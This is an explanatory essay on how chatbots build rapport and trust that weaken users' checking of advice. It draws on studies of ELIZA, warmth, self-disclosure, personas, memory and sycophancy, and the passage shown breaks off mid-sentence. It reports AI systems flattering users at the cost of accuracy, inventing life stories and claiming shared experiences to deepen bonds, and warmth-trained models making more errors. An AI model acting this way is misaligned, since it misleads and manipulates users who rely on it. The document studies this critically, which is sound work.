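# How AI systems build rapport and trust that lower users' defences

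## Rapport, trust and the defences users have

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text until they can continue almost any conversation fluently. Besides answering questions, chatbots can behave as a friend would. They greet a user warmly, ask how last week's exam went, and express sympathy over bad news. Much of this is ordinary friendliness, but it becomes a problem when it leads people to check less than they should. A friendly chatbot can still be wrong, and the company or person behind it may want something from the user.

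Suppose a woman has talked with a chatbot every evening for three weeks about a quarrel with her sister. One night she mentions that money is tight. The chatbot expresses sympathy, recommends a savings account, and asks which bank she uses and how much she has there, so that it can work out what she would gain. She answers both questions and opens the account the next morning. She would not have given these details to a stranger on a train who recommended the same account and asked the same questions.

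Unlike the stranger, the chatbot had rapport with her. Rapport is the sense of mutual attention, goodwill and ease between partners in a conversation. Here it is synthetic rapport, because an AI system's outputs produced it without the human commitment that signs of rapport usually indicate. Her trust is her willingness to rely on the chatbot when she could lose something, in this case her savings, if she is wrong about it. With the stranger, she would have used her defences, the habits that protect people from bad advice and bad intentions. She would have doubted that the account was any good, perhaps compared it with others, and wondered what he stood to gain. She would have kept her balance to herself, said no, and changed seats if he persisted. She could have used the same defences with the chatbot but didn't.

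### What rapport and trust consist of

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, divided rapport into mutual attention, positivity and coordination. Mutual attention means that each partner is absorbed in what the other says or does. Positivity is friendliness and care. Coordination is the feeling of being "in sync", as when two people take turns without awkward pauses. One component can be present without another. Teenage boys squaring up for a fight pay close attention to each other without any warmth, and old friends in a heated argument can be well coordinated without being pleasant.

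Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also proposed that the relative importance of attention, warmth and coordination changes as a relationship develops. New acquaintances expect some awkwardness, so they judge each other mainly by attention and warmth. People who know each other well care more about coordination and don't need to be as nice. The two psychologists accepted that someone can display interest and warmth without feeling either, and that the other person may still feel rapport. They thought coordination was harder to feign because it depends on taking the other's perspective. The changing weights are a hypothesis about face-to-face meetings, based on theories of relationships and the way people talk about "clicking". If it is right, the components that matter most in a first meeting are also the easiest to put into text.

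Trust, unlike rapport, requires something to be at stake. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor it. They distinguished trust from predictability, since a manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. They also drew on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Someone who leaves the house each morning without ever thinking of carrying a weapon has confidence, whereas trust begins when a person sees a risk and accepts it. Much of what looks like trust in chatbots may be confidence in Luhmann's sense. The woman with the savings, for example, gave her balance without it occurring to her that there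 was a risk.

Mayer and colleagues named three grounds on which people judge another party trustworthy. Ability is competence in a specific domain. Benevolence is the other's wish to do one good, as far as one can tell. Integrity is adherence to principles one finds acceptable. In the savings case, ability would mean knowing the market, benevolence would mean wanting her to earn more interest, and integrity would include telling her if a bank had paid for the recommendation. Three weeks of sympathetic talk bear on benevolence at most. They contain no evidence about the chatbot's grasp of interest rates, and none about commissions. (The definition covers parties whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own. The perception is enough, so it can apply to a chatbot without settling whether a chatbot has a will.)

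Trust is therefore an attitude of the person who gives it, while trustworthiness is a property of the party that receives it. *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, by Colquitt and Rodell, used this distinction to study employees and their supervisors. A person can trust another party more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task in hand. Someone with calibrated trust might barely check a letter that a chatbot has tidied up, but look up every drug dose it gives.

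### How people check what they hear

People learn most of what they know from others, which leaves them open to error and deceit. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for managing this risk. Epistemic vigilance, as they call it, means routinely checking whether a speaker is competent and honest before believing what he says. Because this check comes after understanding, a shopper can understand what a salesman wants her to believe without believing it.

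Children consider a speaker's goodwill very early in life when deciding whom to believe. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, tested children between three and five. The three-year-olds already preferred the testimony of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. Children did not understand until four that a statement from someone described as a liar was false, and their ability to spot a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive kept improving through the fifth and sixth years. Adults can reason about deceit, but the study suggests that trusting people because they are nice does not depend on such reasoning.

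People also have a more specialised defence against selling. In 1994 the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about persuaders' motives and tactics and how to cope with them. Once a customer recognises a compliment as a sales technique, she takes it as information about the salesman rather than praise for her taste. But she can do this only if something marks the situation as an attempt to persuade.

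Perceived goodwill can weaken both defences. Checking claims takes effort, and it is sensible to spend less of it on people who wish us well, because they seldom lie to us. But goodwill is evidence of honesty, not competence, and a devoted friend can be hopeless with money. Goodwill also removes the cue that would trigger persuasion knowledge, since a chat about someone's sister doesn't look like a sales pitch. Suspicion also depends on having attention to spare, as an experiment published in 2010 by the communication researcher E.-J. Lee shows. Participants liked a computer that flattered them more than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when Lee gave participants a second task to do at the same time.

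Politeness also discourages checking, because doubting a friend aloud is rude. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* recounts two essays that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in May 2026 about his conversations with Claude. Dawkins wrote that he forgets he is dealing with a machine and feels uncomfortable trying its patience with too many questions. If he suspects that it is not conscious, he keeps this to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. He may have been half joking, and this is only one person's account. But asking questions and voicing doubts are two of the defences in the savings example, and Dawkins describes holding back on both out of courtesy, even though he knew he was talking to a machine.

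### ELIZA

The same combination of knowledge and courtesy appeared sixty years earlier with a far simpler program, ELIZA, which the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who repeats patients' words back to them as questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the full procedure in *ELIZA*. The program scanned the typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it according to a template, and reassembled the pieces with stock words. Any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" could become "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH meant.

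ELIZA's expressions of attention and sympathy were scripted. If a user typed "I am" followed later in the sentence by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", the program could reply that it was sorry to hear it. It could also appear to remember what users said, because it stored a reworked copy of any sentence in which "my" was the leading keyword. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed, a young woman mentions near the start that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program used the stored sentence because "Bullies" contained no keyword, but the question reads like a therapist's insight.

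Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can feign ignorance without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. The patient supplies this assumption himself, and it helps him maintain what Weizenbaum called "his sense of being heard and understood". Weizenbaum thought a speaker would excuse odd replies for a while, but that if he had to excuse too many, his whole image of the other party might collapse.

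In a well-known story, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA over many months, asked to try the program. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares his 1967 and 1976 accounts. In 1967 he stressed that she knew she was talking to a machine, but in 1976 he wrote that short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

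One request for privacy is weak evidence for that conclusion. Someone about to type personal things might want her employer out of the room whatever she believes about the software. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has similarly criticised the story for treating someone who needed an outlet for her feelings as merely foolish. The documents are uncertain too. The Eliza Archaeology project found several versions of the young woman's conversation, with signs that Weizenbaum tidied it for print, and could not identify her or the secretary. The episode supports a more modest conclusion, that knowing ELIZA was a program did not stop a user from treating the exchange as private and personal.

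"Delusion" may be the wrong word, because Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that the illusion requires no abnormal error. People constantly interpret what they see and hear, mostly on thin evidence, and could not function otherwise. They interpreted ELIZA's replies in the same way. On Shrager's reading, Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for studying this process, and he outlined experiments on it but never carried them out. If Shrager is right, it would not be enough to find and protect people prone to delusion, because everyone who can hold a conversation is exposed to some degree.

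The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later described the ELIZA effect as people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". ELIZA mostly returned what users had put in, and they supplied the wisdom themselves. Modern chatbots add to this effect by making misleading statements of their own. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that the plain meaning of some of ChatGPT's statements encourages users to misunderstand how it works and what it can do. Such statements mislead even careful readers who take them literally.

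### Do people respond to computers mindlessly?

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues began testing whether people treat computers as they treat one another, under the title "computers are social actors". They took known findings about how people behave towards each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and often got the same result. In a 1997 study, people did more work for a computer that had earlier helped them, as if returning a favour. In another 1997 study, people rated a tutoring computer with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships, and judged male-voiced computers better on technical subjects. These were desktop machines with no simulated personality, and participants readily agreed that a computer is not a person and that nobody should treat it as one.

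In 2000, Nass and Youngme Moon attributed this to mindlessness, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Cues such as words on the screen, turn-taking and a role that humans usually fill trigger a habitual social script, and the person overlooks signs that the script does not fit. On this account, the participants held no false beliefs but responded without consulting what they believed.

Later work has challenged the account. Researchers who repeated early experiments about thirty years later found that people no longer treated desktop computers as they once had. One explanation is that people have grown familiar with computers. Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan argued in 2020 that people have developed scripts for dealing with machines and don't need to borrow the ones they use with each other. Kaptelinin and Dalli proposed in 2025 that the same device can be a social partner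 or a tool, depending on the activity and what the user expects of it. Lee's result fits neither extreme well, because her participants both liked and distrusted the flattering computer until she gave them something else to think about.

The failed replications do not rule out the original idea for chatbots. The computers of 1994 gave off few social cues, and people are now more used to computers. Chatbots give off many more cues, and companies sell some of them as companions. The replications do undermine any claim that the response is fixed and automatic. The dispute also affects which remedies are likely to work. If people respond mindlessly, AI labelling (telling users that they are talking to an AI system) should do little, because users already know this but do not apply it. If the response depends on context, the way a product presents itself can raise or lower users' guard.

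### Why signs of care tell people less when a machine produces them

Attention from another person is usually a reasonable sign of goodwill. People rarely spend many hours listening to the troubles of a neighbour they care nothing about, because they can't get that time back. In a 1973 study of hiring, the economist Michael Spence gave the general rule that a signal is informative when it is harder to send for those who lack the quality than for those who have it.

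An invented example shows why support is weaker evidence of goodwill when it takes the helper no effort. Suppose half of a person's acquaintances wish her well, and 60 per cent of these would sit up with her through a bad night, compared with 10 per cent of the others. If an acquaintance does sit up with her, the chance that he wishes her well rises from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent, which is 0.5 × 0.6 divided by (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1). If the helper is instead a system that sits up with everybody, whatever its operator intends, both rates become 100 per cent. The formula then gives 50 per cent, so she has learned nothing about intentions. A con man can fake devotion too, but he has time for only a few people, while a chatbot can be attentive to millions on the same night.

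Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal thought coordination was hard to feign, but it protects people less when they talk to an AI system than when they talk to each other. A language model routinely fits each reply to the user's last words, and it never interrupts or leaves an awkward pause. A good summary of a complicated problem is still evidence that the system can handle problems of that kind, and a correctly recalled birthday shows that the company stores birthdays. But people are wrong to treat either as evidence of benevolence.

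### Where the problem comes from

People can deliberately use rapport to lower a user's guard. In a romance scam, for example, a fraudster may use a chatbot to keep up the affectionate messages while hiding his intention to take the victim's money. This can work even if the chatbot has no defect.

Commercial interest is a different case, since the company usually operates openly and may give users something they enjoy. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, earn more when people keep using them. Gleick quotes an advertisement for one, Character.AI, which promises chatbots that "hear you, understand you, and remember you", nearly a list of the signs of attention. Charging a monthly fee for pleasant conversation is no more sinister than charging for a film. But the company's interests conflict with the user's when she would be better off going to bed or cancelling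 her subscription and the company gains if she does neither.

The effect can also arise unintentionally. Developers refine chatbots by asking people to rate different answers and training the model to produce the kind they prefer. If raters prefer agreement and praise to an unwelcome correction, the model learns to agree and praise more. This is one cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become conspicuously flattering. It later named a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one likely cause.

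A single conversation can involve all of these, as when a swindler rents a companion product whose model learned flattery from its raters, but they call for different responses. Police can pursue the swindler, and a regulator can forbid the company to obstruct cancellation, but developers have to measure the model's tendency to flatter and change its training. A user who lowers her guard with a well-meant but mistaken chatbot can lose as much as one who trusts a swindler, so the absence of a schemer is little evidence that she is safe.

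### When rapport is harmless or useful

Much valuable work between people depends on rapport. *On Defining Conversational Coordination and Rapport*, a reply to Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, calls it arguably the central construct for understanding successful helping relationships. Patients are more forthcoming with a doctor they feel at ease with, and in principle a chatbot's patience could help a nervous student admit that she has not understood fractions. Trust also does not have to be low to be safe. Someone who refuses correct advice because the system sounds curt has misjudged how much to trust it, and a friendlier tone that persuades him to accept the advice is an improvement.

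So a better test than the amount of warmth is whether rapport moves users' trust away from the system's actual reliability, or from the actual intent of those who run it. Suppose a chatbot answers nine in ten school arithmetic questions correctly but only six in ten tax questions. Its kind manner passes the test if people accept its arithmetic more readily but still check its tax advice, and fails on tax if they accept both without checking, even if no one meant any harm and the users were content. To apply the test to intent, the woman with the savings account would need to know whether a bank had paid for the recommendation, and whether knowing that would have changed her mind.

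Applying the test requires figures for how often the system is right on the task in question and a record of what users did, including whether they looked anything up, how much they revealed, and whether they left when they wanted to. A transcript alone is not enough. Users' reports of trust are a weak substitute for this evidence, because people may not notice that their guard has dropped.

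## What makes people feel close to a chatbot and trust it

Feeling close to a chatbot and trusting it have partly different causes. In recent experiments, a friendly manner made a chatbot seem more human, but people's trust depended much more on whether it seemed knowledgeable. People felt closer when they felt understood, and possibly also when the other party talked about itself. Most of these experiments measured feelings after a single session, so they are better evidence of how rapport begins than of whether people stopped checking what the chatbot told them.

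### Where the signs of friendship come from

Companies train language models on text that includes letters, novels and forum posts in which people console, tease and confide in each other, so a model can write sympathetically before anyone has trained it to be kind. Later training on raters' preferences can make it friendlier and more flattering, whether or not anyone intended it. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) describes a study in which participants rated sycophantic answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and said they were more likely to return to the flattering AI for advice. They saw both kinds of answer as equally neutral, so they would not have known to mark the flattery down.

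Companies can also aim for a particular personality. One method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, such as conversations in the style of a cheerful companion. A quicker method is to write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator (the business that runs the chatbot) that users normally do not see. A few sentences there can give the chatbot a name, a past and an affectionate manner. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, name OpenAI, Anthropic, Replika and Character.AI among the companies that increasingly design their chatbots to be warm, although training for warmth can make a model less accurate.

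The table below gives an invented example of each sign and its usual origin.

| Sign | Example | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "Lovely to hear from you again!" | Human text, preference feedback, fine-tuning |
| Showing understanding | "So it wasn't the money. It was that she didn't ask you." | Training to fit each reply to what came before |
| Sharing feelings | "That makes me sad too." | Human text, often with a persona or system prompt |
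| Self-disclosure | "I was terrified before my first interview." | Human text, plus a persona with a life story |
| Mirroring | Short, lower-case replies to a user who writes that way | Training to continue text in the same style, sometimes a system prompt |
| Claimed similarity | "I'm a nurse as well." | A persona that the operator wrote or that software built from the user's own words |
| Memory | "How did the exam go?" | Stored notes that the product adds to the model's input |
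| Constant availability | An answer within seconds at three in the morning | Servers that run all night |
| Voice | A soft laugh or a pause | Speech models trained on recordings, and the company's choice of voice |

An operator can remove a persona or a memory feature in minutes, but warmth that a model learned in training appears in every product built on it unless someone instructs the model otherwise.

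### Warmth and competence

Susan Fiske and other social psychologists have argued that people judge each other largely on competence and warmth, meaning how friendly and well-meaning someone seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied both in a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. They analysed the responses of 115 people from the Los Angeles area, whose average age was 21. Each person had 18 short exchanges with the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

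For 58 participants, the prompt set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level, giving nine combinations from cold and inept to friendly and capable. Each of them encountered every combination twice. The other 57 talked to a chatbot that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). All the participants knew they were talking to an AI. After every two exchanges, they used seven-point scales to rate, among other things, how human-like it seemed and how much they trusted it.

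The next table shows how many points the average rating rose when a trait went up from its minimal level.

| Trait | Human-likeness, at medium | Human-likeness, at maximal | Trust, at medium | Trust, at maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.02 | 1.31 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Competence | not significant | not significant | 1.97 | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.46 | 0.49 | not significant | not significant |

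Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did. The effect of warmth levelled off, and going from medium to maximal friendliness made no significant difference to trust or to how human-like the chatbot seemed. Competence kept raising trust up to the highest level, though the last step added only a third of a point. Participants noticed both changes about equally, since between the lowest and highest levels their ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose by 2.8 points and their ratings of its competence by 3.0. The larger effect of competence on trust therefore doesn't seem to be due to the competence instructions changing the replies more.

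An online summary of The Register's *Schmoozebots* (2026) claimed that friendliness and flattery often influence perception and trust more than real improvements in intelligence or accuracy do. This fits the experiment's results for human-likeness, which warmth raised and competence did not. But competence affected trust more than warmth did, and the experiment varied friendliness, not flattery.

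The smaller effect of warmth still matters for users' defences. Kadambi and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and competence in the trust ratings, which suggests that friendliness added roughly half a point of trust whether or not the chatbot seemed capable. Participants also rated friendlier versions about 0.4 points more competent. If a friendly tone makes people trust an inept chatbot more without making it any better, their trust becomes a slightly worse guide to its reliability. However, some of the effect may not come from friendliness, because the coldest versions may also have been less helpful and the prompt described warmth partly in terms of trustworthiness and sincerity.

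The larger effect is also hard to interpret, because participants judged how competent the chatbot seemed. The researchers did not report how accurate its answers were, and a fluent wrong answer might have earned as much trust as a correct one. Participants also had nothing to lose and reported their trust by answering one question. The results therefore concern their attitude towards the chatbot rather than their willingness to rely on it when a mistake would have serious consequences.

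The topic of conversation affected closeness but not trust. Participants in the warmth and competence group rated their closeness to the chatbot by choosing from pictures of two circles, one for themselves and one for the AI, that overlapped by different amounts. Those who had discussed relationships or healthy living chose more overlap (2.51 on average) than those who had discussed history or biology (1.68), and they found the chatbot more human-like.

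### Showing understanding and sharing feelings

In the second group, cognitive empathy raised trust and affective empathy did not. Participants may have trusted the versions with more cognitive empathy because the answers seemed better, rather than because they felt understood. Instructions to show more cognitive empathy raised their ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.8 points, but raised their ratings of how well it took their perspective by only 0.3. Affective empathy did make participants feel slightly closer to the chatbot, so a user may warm to a chatbot that claims to share her sadness without trusting it more.

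Feeling understood seems to matter more for closeness. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted with a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. Background instructions made the chatbot warm and empathetic for one group and factual and task-oriented for another, while a third group used its default style. Participants felt closer to the warm version, found the conversation more satisfying and thought the chatbot more capable of emotion. The default version did about as well as the factual one, so in this case the operator's instructions to be warm made the difference.

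In the second experiment, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk or personal questions. Tone again had the strongest influence, and personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. These questions led people to say more about themselves, which gave the chatbot more opportunities to reply supportively, and people who felt understood and cared for also felt closer.

The researchers could control the chatbot's tone and questions, but not whether participants felt understood. People who already felt close to the chatbot may have been more likely to say it understood them. So the evidence that a warm style causes closeness is stronger than the evidence for each step in between. Still, the account fits what happened with ELIZA, whose users felt heard although the program only rearranged their words. A modern model can restate a user's problem accurately and add a point they had missed,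 so they have to read much less understanding into its replies.

### Self-disclosure

People often become friends by taking turns telling each other personal facts and feelings, which psychologists call self-disclosure. A chatbot has had no childhood or first job, but its training text describes many of them, so a short instruction is enough to get it to make up a plausible life story.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested such invented lives on 492 university students in Germany. The study used the Fast Friends procedure, in which two strangers answer the same personal questions and read each other's replies. Each participant spent about 15 minutes on either eight small-talk questions or eight "deep-talk" questions, such as what their most treasured memory was and what they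 valued most in a friendship.

Participants received prewritten answers, with random pauses inserted by the software so that a partner seemed to be typing. Six people had written the human answers in a laboratory. Google's PaLM 2 model had written the AI's answers in February 2024, after a one-sentence instruction to invent six students and answer for each of them. At the end, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles.

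The first study had 322 participants, who all believed their partner was human. After deep talk, those who had read the AI's answers reported an average closeness of 4.48, compared with 3.85 for those who had read answers from real people. After small talk, those who had read human answers reported more closeness, 4.33 compared with 3.82, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that people would feel closer to humans, especially after deep talk.

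Kleinert and colleagues attributed the AI's lead to its self-disclosure. A program that counts words about the self, emotions and social life scored the AI's deep-talk answers at 38.0 and the human answers at 32.3, and participants felt closer to partners who scored higher. The researchers suggest that people hold back because a listener might react badly or misuse what they say, and that a model doesn't face these risks. An AI system's admission of fear is therefore weaker evidence of trust than a person's, just as attention is weaker evidence when it takes no effort.

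The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The study used only six human partners and six invented ones, and the partner's score accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in closeness. Counting emotional words is also a poor measure of how much a person has revealed. The human writers were sitting in the same room as the stranger who they thought would read their answers, which may have made them more reserved than they would be online.

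The second study tested AI labelling using only deep talk. It combined 164 participants from the first study with 170 new ones who believed that their partner was an AI. In each group, some read the human answers and others read the AI's. Average closeness was 3.72 under the AI label and 4.17 under the human label. The answers were the same under both labels, so the label must have caused the difference. Participants under the AI label also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198, which the researchers took as a sign of lower motivation.

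Labelling the partner as an AI did not prevent closeness. Participants who knew or believed that their partner was an AI moved up about one point on the nine-point scale from just after the introductions to the end of the conversation, compared with 1.2 points for those who believed their partner was human.

According to the paper's full title, AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the results support this less firmly than the title suggests. The researchers tested whether the AI's lead over the human answers depended on the label and found no significant interaction (p = 0.155). Labelling answers as AI clearly reduced closeness overall, but it may or may not have removed the AI's advantage.

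The study's design also limits what it can show about chatbots in use. The answers were prepared in advance, so none responded to anything the participant had written. A live chatbot could do better by showing that it had understood, or worse by making an obvious mistake. The study used PaLM 2, which is far behind current models. The participants were heterosexual students aged 18 to 35, always paired with a partner of the same gender, in an exercise designed to create closeness quickly.

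The researchers also tried to measure trust, using a trust game in which participants decided how much money to hand to a partner who might not return the favour. Nearly half (47.4 per cent) handed over the maximum, so the game could not distinguish well between the groups, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. The experiment therefore measured how close people felt, but not whether closeness led them to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

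### Mirroring and claimed similarity

Mirroring means adopting a partner's style, such as sentence length, slang or formality. A language model does some of this without instructions, because it learned to continue text in the same style. Ordinary users seem to pay attention to how a conversation flows. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about food and cooking, then asked what had made it seem human or not. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent its grasp of their perspective and 23 per cent its speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, but 75 per cent rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly in a questionnaire, so it is unwise to read too much into answers to such questions.

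The same team then tried to vary how human-like the chatbot seemed to 2,400 people in six countries. A sociable version was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted its personality to the user's style. Other changes gave the chatbot a human name, emoji, informal language and varying response times. Together, these changes raised its human-likeness rating by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but did not raise trust in every country. Because the sociable version combined style-matching with warmth and follow-up questions, the experiment did not isolate the effect of style-matching.

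A chatbot can go further and claim to have had the same experiences as the user. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives a chatbot an invented past to suit the user. The system first asks about the user's main worry and checks after every two turns whether it has enough information. It then writes five characters who have faced a similar worry but differ in details such as age or profession. The user picks one, and the system adds that character's background and story to the chatbot's instructions. In one conversation, the chatbot told an invented story about becoming more visible to senior managers and winning a promotion.

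The researchers tested the system on people with real career worries and analysed data from 170 of them. One group talked to the matched character, another to a plain chatbot with no persona, and a third to a chatbot that could make brief, general remarks about its own preferences or feelings. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the matched character's relevance to them at 5.75 on average, against 4.19 for the plain chatbot and 4.24 for the one with general remarks. Average ratings for feeling a bond with the chatbot were 4.26, 2.89 and 3.25 respectively.

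General self-disclosure therefore added little, while a story fitted to the user's situation added a good deal. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kleinert and colleagues' findings, because their invented students gave full answers to personal questions rather than passing remarks. It suggests that what a chatbot says about itself matters more than whether it talks about itself.

Part of the gain may come from choice, since only the group with matched characters chose their partner, and people tend to find something more relevant when they pick it themselves. Even in that group, the average bond rating was barely above the middle of the scale. Oh and colleagues did not measure whether participants followed the character's advice or checked it. They warn that in areas such as medicine or trauma, a character that pretends to have shared the user's experience could create undue trust and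 discourage people from seeking professional help.

### Memory, constant availability and voice

A language model does not by itself remember earlier conversations. Chatbot products provide memory by storing notes or old conversations, selecting those that seem relevant and including them in the text the model receives before it answers. With just one stored line about a user's exam, the chatbot can ask the next week how the exam went.

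The best recent evidence about personal treatment is *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who had used chatbots for emotional support. The researchers estimated how strongly each of several perceived qualities predicted trust, after accounting for the others. On a standardised scale, where zero means no relationship, privacy scored 0.49, personalisation 0.26 and human-likeness, which included empathy, 0.15. Personalisation meant tailoring replies to the user's needs, preferences and history, so the figure does not isolate the effect of memory. However, the researchers cite earlier work in which users named the lack of memory between sessions as one of the main failings of mental health chatbots.

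Human-likeness was the weakest of the three, which fits the modest effect of warmth on trust in the Los Angeles experiment. The high figure for privacy is harder to interpret because it measures how private people felt their conversations were, and most users cannot see how a company stores or uses what they type. People who already trust a chatbot may also assume their conversations are private, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first. The answers about privacy and trust were so closely related that the two sets of questions may partly measure the same attitude.

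Chatbots need no special training to be available at any hour. None of the experiments above isolated the effect of constant availability on closeness or trust. In the survey, perceived benefits, which the researchers say include round-the-clock availability and support without judgement, predicted how often people used a chatbot somewhat better than trust did (0.48 against 0.35). Availability at least gives every other sign more chances to have an effect. A chatbot won't end a late conversation, as a friend who has to get up for work eventually will, unless its makers have designed it to.

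The evidence on voice is even thinner, because the experiments on closeness and trust described here all used text. Oh and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Kwan Min Lee and Clifford Nass, in which a computer voice gave people a stronger sense of social presence when its personality matched their own. Kleinert and colleagues expect that voices and animated faces could make an AI partner more lifelike, but add that people might recoil from one that seemed too human.

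### Who trusts a chatbot with their feelings

In a survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, the factors that predicted trust in a chatbot varied by country, age and gender. Human-likeness predicted trust most strongly in Britain and the United States (0.30), less strongly in France, Germany and the Netherlands (0.14), and not significantly in Italy and Spain. The relationship was also close to zero among people aged 45 and over. Privacy mattered more to women's trust than to men's. The survey covered only people who already used chatbots for emotional support, so it left out those who avoided them because of distrust.

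Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found experimentally that some human-like features that increased reported trust in countries such as Brazil reduced it in others, such as Japan. Results from young people in Los Angeles or students in Germany may therefore be a poor guide to how users elsewhere will respond.

The situation also matters. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao of AI systems that give advice on moral questions. People's trust in the adviser depended not on friendliness alone but on whether its style suited the seriousness of the situation and on the ethical choices it made. A jolly tone that people like in a chat about dinner could make them trust a chatbot less when it is advising on a parent's medical treatment.

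The survey also found that trust did not significantly predict how often people aged 45 and over, or people without a college degree, used chatbots for emotional support, but the practical benefits they saw in chatbots did. There were signs of the same pattern among people who placed themselves low on the social ladder, though the researchers consider that result tentative. A man who can't afford a therapist may tell a chatbot about his marriage because it is free and available at any hour, even if he doesn't trust it much. He still relies on it, but a questionnaire about trust would not identify him as at risk.

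## Why models trained to be warm make more errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to sound friendlier and found that all five then made more factual errors. Friendliness also raised trust slightly in the Los Angeles experiment, so developers who make a chatbot warmer may be making it less reliable even as users trust it more.

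### How kindness and error can go together

People often soften the truth to be kind. They praise a dull wedding speech, or tell a friend that the interview probably went better than it felt. In the human text that models learn from, sympathetic words may often appear with reassurance and seldom with flat contradiction. Training a model to use more sympathetic words could therefore also make it reassure people more, even if nobody asked for it.

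Ibrahim and colleagues started from this hypothesis. They also suggest that fine-tuning may have amplified a tendency the models had already learned from raters' preferences. Their experiment measured the effect on answers, so its results cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

There is some evidence that warmth and sycophancy are linked inside a model. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for sycophantic answers, subtract the average for other answers, and use the difference to push the model towards or away from sycophancy as it writes. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, did this with Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Pushing it away from sycophancy cut its sycophancy score from 85 to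 46, but also cut its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Pushing it towards warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged at 84.5, perhaps because the score was already near its ceiling. The test therefore could not show whether making this model warmer also makes it more sycophantic.

### The experiment

For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher selected 1,617 conversations from a public collection of about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had donated. The selection contained 3,667 replies and was balanced between factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and other uses. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to sound warmer. Its instructions, printed in full in the paper, were to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend while keeping every fact unchanged. They asked for empathy, reassurance, informal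 language, the word "we" and validation of the user's feelings.

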